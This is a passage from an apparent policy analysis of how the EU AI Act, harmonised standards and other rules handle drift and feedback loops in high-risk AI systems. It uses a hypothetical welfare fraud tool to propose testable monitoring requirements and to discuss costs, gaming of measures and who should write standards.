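Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score people's creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms those groups may suffer, and update the assessment if they consider any part of it out of date. The welfare agency should therefore have updated its assessment when women became the main group under investigation. But the duty to update depends on the deployer's own view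 of what has changed, so an agency that never compares groups has no reason to update its assessment.

### When drift becomes a serious incident

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the provider to report it within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement, such as the same unlawful practice by one company in three member states at once. The authority that receives a report of a rights breach must inform the public bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality bodies.

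This duty suits sudden failures better than drift. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. At month 12, the welfare tool still performs as planned, and the agency can still argue that its investigations are justified. By month 18, the tool's performance has deviated and that argument is hard to sustain, so the case for a report is much stronger.

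Article 73's reporting deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Dutch benefits department did not examine its model's output as a whole for more than six years, so under a similar rule the deadline might not have started until then. A short deadline therefore helps only if a separate duty requires organisations to look for unequal treatment.

After a report, Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that immediately retrained a faulty model and discarded the old version could destroy the evidence needed to distinguish drift from a feedback loop.

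For AI in medical devices, and for some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires reports only of rights breaches. This is the part of the "serious incident" definition that is hardest to apply to gradual harm.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed and altered several of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The requirements for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as benefits, hiring and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The reasons given in the regulation are delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

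Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, whose application date did not change. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until the new dates, so in practice providers will have little to monitor or report under these articles before then.

High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date may be exempt for longer, because the Act's duties for such systems apply to them only after a significant change in their design. A lender could release a credit model in November 2027 and use it unchanged for ten years without having to monitor it under Article 72. Drift is a particular danger for such a model, and the rule gives the lender a reason not to update it. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

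The amendments also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The regulation describes this as more flexible for providers, but it also makes their monitoring results less likely to be comparable.

The new Article 4a is the change that helps monitoring most. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, again with particular emphasis on outputs that influence later inputs. The benefits agency could therefore check its results by ethnicity. It would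 not need Article 4a to compare men and women, because sex is not a special category.

Article 4a permits such checks but does not require deployers to make them, and its conditions make long-term monitoring difficult. An organisation may use special categories of data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not pass them to others. A deployer that knows applicants' ethnicity therefore could not send individual records to the provider, which has the main duty to monitor. It could probably send anonymous totals for each group, although totals for very small groups might still identify people.

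Bodies that protect fundamental rights now have to request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If necessary, that authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask an organisation directly.

### The standards that will fill in the details

The Act leaves most technical choices to harmonised standards. In a standardisation request of 23 June 2025, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas. This request replaced one from 2023 after long delays, yet it set a deadline only ten weeks away, on 31 August 2025. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

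Under the request, the robustness standard must cover every element of Article 15(4), so it must deal with feedback loops, at least for systems that continue to learn. It is unclear from the request whether manual retraining counts as continuing to learn. The request also focuses the standards on risks from a system's design and development. Their writers could treat a predictable feedback loop as a design risk, but might leave out an unforeseeable change among applicants.

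Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and criteria that others can check objectively. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. CUSUM, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s, would meet that definition more easily than the recent betting tests.

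One of the ten areas is quality management, the subject of EN 18286. It concerns the written procedures a provider uses to ensure compliance, which Article 17 requires to cover post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that meets it gets a presumption of conformity only with the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider could therefore have monitoring procedures that meet the standard but no presumption that its system handles feedback loops adequately.

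CEN and CENELEC were still behind schedule on their standards for the AI Act when the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026. The standards on risk management, on accuracy and robustness, and on datasets are the most likely to determine what providers must do about drift and feedback. Until the Commission cites them, each provider must decide for itself how to meet Articles 9, 10 and 15 and justify its choices. Each standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act and lists relevant requirements the standard does not cover. This annex is the first place to check whether the robustness standard covers feedback loops.

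### What triggers a review under other rules

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Organisations that adopt it must assess their systems' effects on people at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes. They choose the intervals and what to measure. Certification creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission's request allows European standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose.

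IEEE 7003, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias from an international engineers' association, deals with drift more directly. It calls for developers to keep a "bias profile", a record of how they considered bias throughout a system's life, and to watch for changes in the data and in how inputs relate to outcomes.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned updates to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it generally needs one for a significant change outside the plan. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining when the model detects fewer than 85% of cases, and allow release only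 if the new version detects at least 90% among both men and women.

This resembles the planned changes in Article 43(4), but FDA staff review the plan before the manufacturer may use it, while the provider of a welfare tool in the EU assesses its own. Even a reviewed plan can fail if it relies on the wrong data. For example, a manufacturer that retrained on ordinary hospital records could follow its plan exactly and still repeat the loop in Adam and colleagues' simulations.

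New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits. Colorado's 2024 AI act required deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact both every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. They also had to review each system for discrimination every year and report any they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Like the EU's AI Act, it exempted changes caused by continued learning if the deployer had planned and documented them. Colorado replaced the act in 2026, so the table describes only the 2024 text.

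| Rule | What triggers a review | Does drift alone trigger one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | An unplanned change that affects compliance, a serious incident or a risk found by monitoring | Only if monitoring detects it |
| EU AI Act, deployers covered by Article 27 | First use, or the deployer's view that its assessment is out of date | Only if the deployer notices it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A planned date or a proposed significant change | No, but the next planned review may find it |
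| IEEE 7003 | Signs of bias or drift during continued evaluation | Yes, if the developer detects it |
| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the plan, or a condition that the plan sets | Only if the plan makes it a condition |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | One year since the last audit | No, but the next audit may find it |
| Colorado, 2024 act | A yearly date, a substantial modification or the discovery of discrimination | No, but the next yearly review may find it |

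None of these rules sets a general limit on how far a gap between groups may widen before someone must review the system. A rule that requires a review only when the tool changes would not trigger one in the first year of the welfare example, because nobody changed the tool. A yearly review would find the gap at month 12, but if the gap had widened steadily, the tool would by then have flagged about 900 more honest women than at its original rate.

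## How a product standard could require these safeguards

A standard can specify what a provider must do, what result it must achieve or what test its monitor must pass. This choice determines what an assessor can check. For most high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, including benefits, the provider's own staff will do the assessment, and a vague clause lets them judge their own work by their own criteria.

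### Process, performance and test clauses

A process clause requires a task, such as writing a monitoring plan. A performance clause requires a result, such as keeping a disparity measure within a limit. A test clause requires the monitor to detect a change that an assessor has put into a copy of the data.

| Clause | Example for the welfare tool | What an assessor can verify | How a harmful tool could still pass |
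|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The provider has a plan for comparing groups | The plan exists and staff follow it | The plan relies on data that cannot reveal the harm |
| Performance | The false positive rates of men and women stay within 5 points of each other | The gap in past records, if they include outcomes for people the tool did not flag | The gap opens after the check |
| Test | The monitor detects a planted rise in women's false positive rate | How often and how soon the alarm goes off, with and without a change | The real change differs from the planted one, or nobody responds to the alarm |

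Process clauses are the easiest to write and to satisfy. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, give the example of PIP, a company whose breast implants contained industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them. A certifier had approved the implants after auditing PIP's quality management system, and the rules did not require it to inspect the implants themselves. Similarly, an assessor could approve a monitoring plan for the welfare tool that tracks only the share of investigations that find fraud. That share stayed the same in the first year while the gap between men and women widened.

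A performance clause deals with the harm directly, but nobody can verify compliance before release, because the gap depends on who applies later. A single limit also won't suit every system. In its 2024 paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It asks instead for clear criteria by which providers choose them, and for evidence that the choices are appropriate. It also warns that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

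A test clause can be strict about the monitor without setting one limit for every system. For the welfare tool, the assessor could use records from the year when officials checked every application. The tool flags 9% of the honest women in those records. The assessor marks one in 16 of the unflagged honest women as flagged, which raises the rate to about 15%, then gives the monitor the unchanged records followed by the altered ones. The clause could require the monitor to raise an alarm within 250 honest women after the change begins in at least 80% of runs, and to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs of the same length without a change.

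The clause must also specify how many runs the assessor needs. With 50 runs, a monitor that really detects 77% of such changes would pass by luck more than a third of the time. With 1,000 runs, it would pass about 1% of the time.

The assessor can plant another change to expose selective labels. They raise fraud among steady earners from 1% to 4%, then delete the outcomes of everyone the tool did not flag. A monitor that learns only from investigated cases will not detect the change, however good its statistical methods are. The provider can pass only by adding a source of outcomes for people the tool does not flag.

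Test clauses also suit the European Commission's review of draft standards. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described the checklist it will use. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern a product's design and properties instead of a company's competence or resources. A planted-change test fits this checklist better than a duty to employ a fairness expert. But the test shows only that the alarm works, so a standard still needs process clauses on how people respond when it goes off.

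### How general the standard should be

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can assess robustness without saying which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. The paper compares two neural networks that read medical images, one for kidney cancer and one for tuberculosis. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network against deliberate manipulation of the images and the tuberculosis network on patients from a different country. The systems look similar, but a standard that required only one of these tests for both would miss a relevant risk.

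The JRC wants a few general requirements that are still clear enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible and propose a layered approach instead. General standards would set shared principles, standards for each domain would identify its risks, and a repository would collect methods, including remedies for feedback loops, that providers can use and add to.

For the welfare tool, the general standard could require the seven parts described below. A standard for benefits could name the groups to compare and the changes to plant, and the repository could hold the test code. But the methods providers add to the repository would only be informative. Given the JRC's warning about guidance, any rule providers must follow has to be in a standard itself.

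### A requirement for the welfare tool

The provider first maps every path by which the tool's outputs could reach its later data. It checks whether an earlier decision could have changed the value of each input and each training label, and whether decisions could change who applies or how officials record outcomes. The provider should include paths it cannot measure and say why, so that an assessor can tell a known gap from an oversight.

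Next, the provider names the rights at stake, the groups to compare and a measure for each right. For non-discrimination, it could compare flag rates and false positive rates by sex, age and nationality. It could also compare them for combinations of these, such as migrant women, a group an adviser in Amsterdam had worried about. For social protection, it could record how long honest applicants wait for payment, including the longest waits. For privacy, it could count the honest people whose bank statements an investigator opens.

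These measures concern harm to applicants. The JRC notes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. An agency's own risks, such as undetected fraud, differ from the risks to the people it investigates. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

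The provider must also give reasons for each measure, because even a familiar measure such as accuracy can be useless. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) point out in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* that where fraud is rare, a model that never predicts fraud is highly accurate. At release, 1.9% of the welfare agency's applicants commit fraud, so a program that flagged nobody would classify 98.1% of them correctly. The tool classifies only 90.1% correctly, because it wrongly flags 1,800 people and misses 180 frauds.

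For each measure, the provider then states the smallest change the monitor can reliably detect and how long detection takes. The agency receives about 830 applications from women a month. A single test of their flag rate needs no outcome data and could detect a rise from 10% to 12% in under two months. In that time, the tool would flag about 30 more women than at the old rate. The provider should report the number of additional people flagged as well as the delay, because a larger system could flag thousands more in the same two months.

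Measuring false positive rates requires case outcomes, some of which must come from a source the tool does not control. The agency could investigate a random sample of all applicants, hide the reason for selection from the official until the case is closed, and keep paying benefits in the meantime. A second official could review some case files without seeing the score, to find cases where a colleague recorded a missed deadline as fraud. The provider cannot carry out these checks, but it can build the random selection into the tool.

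A review should start at least once a year, and also whenever one of a list of conditions occurs. For this tool, the list could include:

- a monthly flag rate above 15% for any group large enough to measure;
- less fraud in the tool's investigations than in the random sample;
- a new source of data on earnings;
- harsher penalties for applicants' mistakes.

If women's flag rate rose steadily from 10% to 30% over the first year, the monthly figure would almost certainly exceed 15% by the end of month 5. By then, the tool would have flagged about 160 more honest women than at its original rate, compared with about 900 more by the time of a yearly review. In the second year, the new wage data from employers would trigger a review before anyone had measured a change in fraud.

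Each alarm needs a planned response, a person responsible and a deadline. The agency first looks for the cause, since retraining can make a feedback loop worse. If it cannot justify the difference between groups, it suspends the tool's referrals and uses a fallback process whose disparities it has already measured. It also has to remedy the harm already done, so the tool should be able to list everyone a given version flagged. The agency can then write to them, correct wrong decisions and remove unjustified investigations from their files and the training data. A product standard cannot set compensation, but without this list the agency may be unable to find the people it owes compensation.

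Finally, the records must let an outsider repeat the analysis. The JRC suggests a minimum set of items to log, such as times, software versions and users' decisions, and a plan that explains which events the system logs. The welfare tool should also log the score and cut-off, whether it selected a case by score or at random, whether the official saw the flag, and when the outcome became known. Totals are not enough, because Guidehouse could use them to check Meta's arithmetic but could not verify the totals themselves. Because the Act restricts the sharing of data on ethnicity or health, the outsider may have to run the analysis on the agency's computers.

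The table gives a possible check for each part and separates what existing proposals support from what is new here.

| Part | A check the assessor could make | Existing support | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of paths | Add an investigation to a test applicant's file and see whether the score changes | Tamponi and colleagues propose mapping possible disturbances and their causes | Tracing every path from outputs to later data |
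| Rights, groups and measures | Calculate results for a group that the provider left out | The JRC asks for reasoned choices of metrics | A measure for each named right |
| Detectable change and delay | Plant changes and count the alarms | The JRC asks providers to test whether their safeguards work | The planted-change test, and delay counted in people |
| Independent outcomes | Compare the random draws with the full list of applicants | The AI Act requires representative data | Random checks as a condition of conformity |
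| Triggers for review | Enter a changed condition in a test copy and see whether a review opens | Liu suggests starting audits when assessment ratios diverge | A list that includes changes in data sources and penalties |
| Responses | Hold a drill and time how long referrals take to stop | The AI Act requires deployers to suspend use in some cases | A list of affected people for redress |
| Records | Recalculate one quarter's results from the logs | The JRC proposes minimum logs and a logging plan | Repetition by an outsider as the test of adequate records |

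### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The provider has the main legal duty to monitor, but the deployer holds most of the data. The welfare tool's provider does not know who appealed, how long payments took or what officials found. If a standard simply required the provider to monitor false positive rates, the provider could not comply without the deployer's help.

The Act requires deployers to monitor AI systems according to the provider's instructions. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this duty adds much. Deployers often already have similar duties under liability law. The usual justification for such duties is that whoever operates a product knows most about it, but this may not hold for AI, where the provider sometimes has more technical control.

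This criticism is fair if "monitoring" means watching how the model behaves. It is weaker for harms to rights, because even a provider with complete control of a model cannot see which of an agency's applicants were honest. A sensible division of the work follows what each side can observe. The provider chooses the measures with the deployer, builds the monitor and the logs, and passes the planted-change test before release. The deployer runs the random checks, records outcomes and group membership, and sends the provider totals for each group.

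Combining deployers' totals speeds up detection when a change affects all of them. Suppose ten agencies use the tool, and each month every agency learns the outcomes of 20 honest members of a group. Alone, an agency would need more than a year to detect a rise in the group's false positive rate from 10% to 15%. If the rate rises at every agency, the provider could detect it from the combined figures in under six weeks. But if it rises at only one, the combined rate increases only to 10.5%, and detecting that would take more than nine years. The provider should therefore check both the combined results and each agency's own, and tell the agencies which changes can't be detected quickly from either.

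A product standard binds the provider, not the agency, so it has to secure the agency's part indirectly. It can require the provider's instructions to specify the comparisons and the random checks, and the Act then obliges the agency to follow those instructions. It could also require a technical safeguard, such as a tool that stops referring cases when outcomes from the random checks are three months overdue. Assessors can easily test this safeguard, but if it is triggered, an agency that is short of staff would suddenly have to select cases without the tool. The provider should therefore build in warnings that appear well before the deadline.

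Better drafting of the standard can therefore answer most of the objection that deployers hold the data, but it cannot help when an agency would rather go without the tool than collect any outcome data.

### Gaming the measures

A fixed measure gives organisations a reason to improve the number instead of how they treat people. At month 12, for example, the welfare agency could meet the 5-point limit in the table above without making any woman better off, by flagging about 1,360 more honest men a year.

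A standard can prevent this by requiring the number of honest people flagged in each group to be reported along with the gap. Other tricks are harder to block. An agency could change what it records as fraud, choose a period with unusually good results, or merge a badly treated group with a larger one. If the provider sets its definitions, periods and groups before release and logs every later change, an assessor can at least see that they have changed.

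Providers could also tune a monitor to the planted changes they expect. The standard should therefore publish the kinds of change an assessor may plant, but let the assessor choose the size, timing and group at random. This works only if the assessor is independent, because a provider that assesses itself controls its own test.

Smuha and Yeung cite a study by Larson and Jordan that compared toy safety in the EU, where producers certify their own toys, and the US, where independent bodies must test them. It found that recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU. Recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for faults, so the ratio may exaggerate the difference in safety. The finding is still a reason to have outsiders run the test for tools that affect many people. A standard can describe an outside test, but only lawmakers can make one compulsory for systems that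 the Act now lets providers certify themselves.

### Costs for small firms

Monitoring is proportionally more expensive for smaller companies. A lender needs about 250 known outcomes to detect a rise in its false positive rate from 10% to 15%, whether it has 500 applicants or 5 million. If checking each outcome cost €100, the total of €25,000 would come to €50 per applicant for the small lender and half a cent for the large one.

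Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025, and reported that the burden falls disproportionately on small firms. They chose participants to represent different interests, and the German AI Association supported the study. The study is good evidence of what companies worry about, but it does not measure compliance costs.

Vague rules have costs too, and these are also hardest on small firms. A large company can pay lawyers to decide what "as far as possible" means, as Smuha and Yeung observe about the Act in general. A small company would save money if a standard gave it a tested monitor, ready-made planted changes and a worked example. Tamponi and colleagues' repository could supply all three.

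The standard could also allow a small provider to detect only larger changes, as long as the provider discloses this. This allowance should depend on how many people the system affects and how badly a mistake would hurt them, rather than on how many employees the provider has. Otherwise a company with 12 staff could sell a tool to a national benefits agency and have lighter duties than a bank with a few hundred loan applicants.

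A well-drafted standard can reduce the fixed costs of software and paperwork, but collecting data on outcomes will still cost money. For a small lender, even a modest set of random checks could mean lending to people it would normally refuse.

### The case for simpler rules

Detailed regulation can drive out a monitored tool and leave people with an unmonitored process, which is a stronger argument against it than cost alone. If compliance is slow and uncertain, companies may stop offering high-risk systems, which is one of the effects Hacker and colleagues report from their interviews. Agencies would then rely on officials' judgement, which can also be biased and which no product standard covers. Amsterdam found bias among its caseworkers only because it was testing a model.

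Hacker and colleagues would keep monitoring but want clearer rules, fewer overlaps with other laws and more attention to results. For instance, they would let a provider correct bias in the data, the model or its outputs, if it can show that the correction works. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is more critical of the Act, arguing that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time.

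A test clause addresses much of this criticism because it leaves the method to the provider. A small firm could use CUSUM, a betting test or something simpler, as long as the monitor catches the planted changes. The seven parts above could still grow into hundreds of pages, and the JRC itself warns that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive". For a frozen tool with one deployer, a few pages and a test report may be enough.

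Relying on liability alone would not work for these harms. People must know they have been harmed before they can sue, and an honest woman under investigation cannot see that the system now flags women three times as often as before. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defects that arise as a system learns, as Hacker and colleagues note, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under it. Simpler rules can replace much of the documentation, but the comparison between groups is still needed.

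### Whether a standard can protect a right

Smuha and Yeung seriously doubt that anyone can translate fundamental rights into general, measurable standards without distorting them. European standards must contain requirements that assessors can verify objectively. An engineer can observe and measure the risks from a chemical or a machine, but whether someone has infringed a right depends on the scope of that right and on the particular situation. A court may also ask whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

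The welfare example supports them. The gap between men and women is almost the same at months 12 and 18, but the agency's justification is much weaker at month 18, so no limit on the gap could distinguish the two situations. Comparing groups also would not have resolved the complaint of the Finnish man whom a credit company refused without looking at his own finances.

This objection is convincing against a performance clause that treats a gap below 5 points as lawful, but much less so against a clause that uses the size of the gap to decide when a person must review it. Under the second kind of clause, the standard would set the limit that triggers a review, and someone with expertise in equality law would judge whether the difference is justified and record the reasons.

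If a provider meets a cited standard, anyone who claims a breach of the requirements it covers has to prove it, and in practice providers may come to treat a monitor that raises no alerts as proof that they respect people's rights. The standard should therefore state that passing the test covers only the duty to monitor, and that a credible individual complaint leads to a review regardless of the averages. Even with this wording, a test cannot determine how much remaining risk to a right is acceptable. Someone still has to decide that under the Act's rules on risk management.

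Defenders of standards can point out that without a standard, each provider interprets the Act's general wording for itself, normally with no outside check before release, and a judge seldom weighs the individual case. A public authority that later investigates has no agreed test to hold the provider to. Even an imperfect test gives the authority, and a person who complains, something definite to ask for.

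### Who should write it

The people who write a standard also make political choices, such as which groups to compare and how many people a tool may wrongly flag before anyone has to act. Smuha and Yeung argue that European standards bodies are poorly suited to make these choices. Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while civil society groups struggle to take part. Most of the experts are engineers and computer scientists with little training in rights. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states have a binding veto over the standards. Lewis and colleagues add that the committee for AI standards can adopt texts from international bodies, where smaller European groups have even less influence.

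The European Commission gives the best defence of the process. Its officials attend the committee's meetings, and a dozen Commission experts reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and Parliament or a member state can formally object to one the Commission has cited. EU-funded organisations for small firms, consumers, trade unions and the environment follow the work. The small firms' organisation leads the working group on risk management, and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, also takes part. Writing technical tests also requires people who know the technology, many of whom work in industry.

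The Commission adds that, in a March 2025 survey, more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. That figure is hard to assess because it counts independent experts together with rights organisations, and the Commission acknowledges that it has no access to experts' affiliations beyond the national body that appointed them. The figure also does not show who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting.

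The Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published two days later, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, still called for more openness.

Some reform is under way. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to harmonised standards. The Commission holds that this applies only after it has cited a standard, so drafts can stay closed. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would write free access into law, strengthen duties to involve civil society and small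 firms, and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

Drafting can limit what a private committee decides, although it cannot make the committee democratic. Engineers are well qualified to specify how an assessor introduces a test change and counts alarms. But a public body should set the level at which a gap requires a review, after consulting equality bodies and people who receive benefits. The Commission could set such levels in common specifications, which it may adopt if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. However, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt any at that stage.

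The first levels will probably be wrong for some systems. Lewis and colleagues regard methods for managing risks to rights as immature and want authorities, companies and affected people to learn from the Act's early years through shared, open data. For the welfare tool, the agency would publish the results of the planted-change tests, the alarms and its responses to them. Other agencies could then see which levels produced too many false alarms and which let harm continue for months, without waiting four years for a new edition of the standard.
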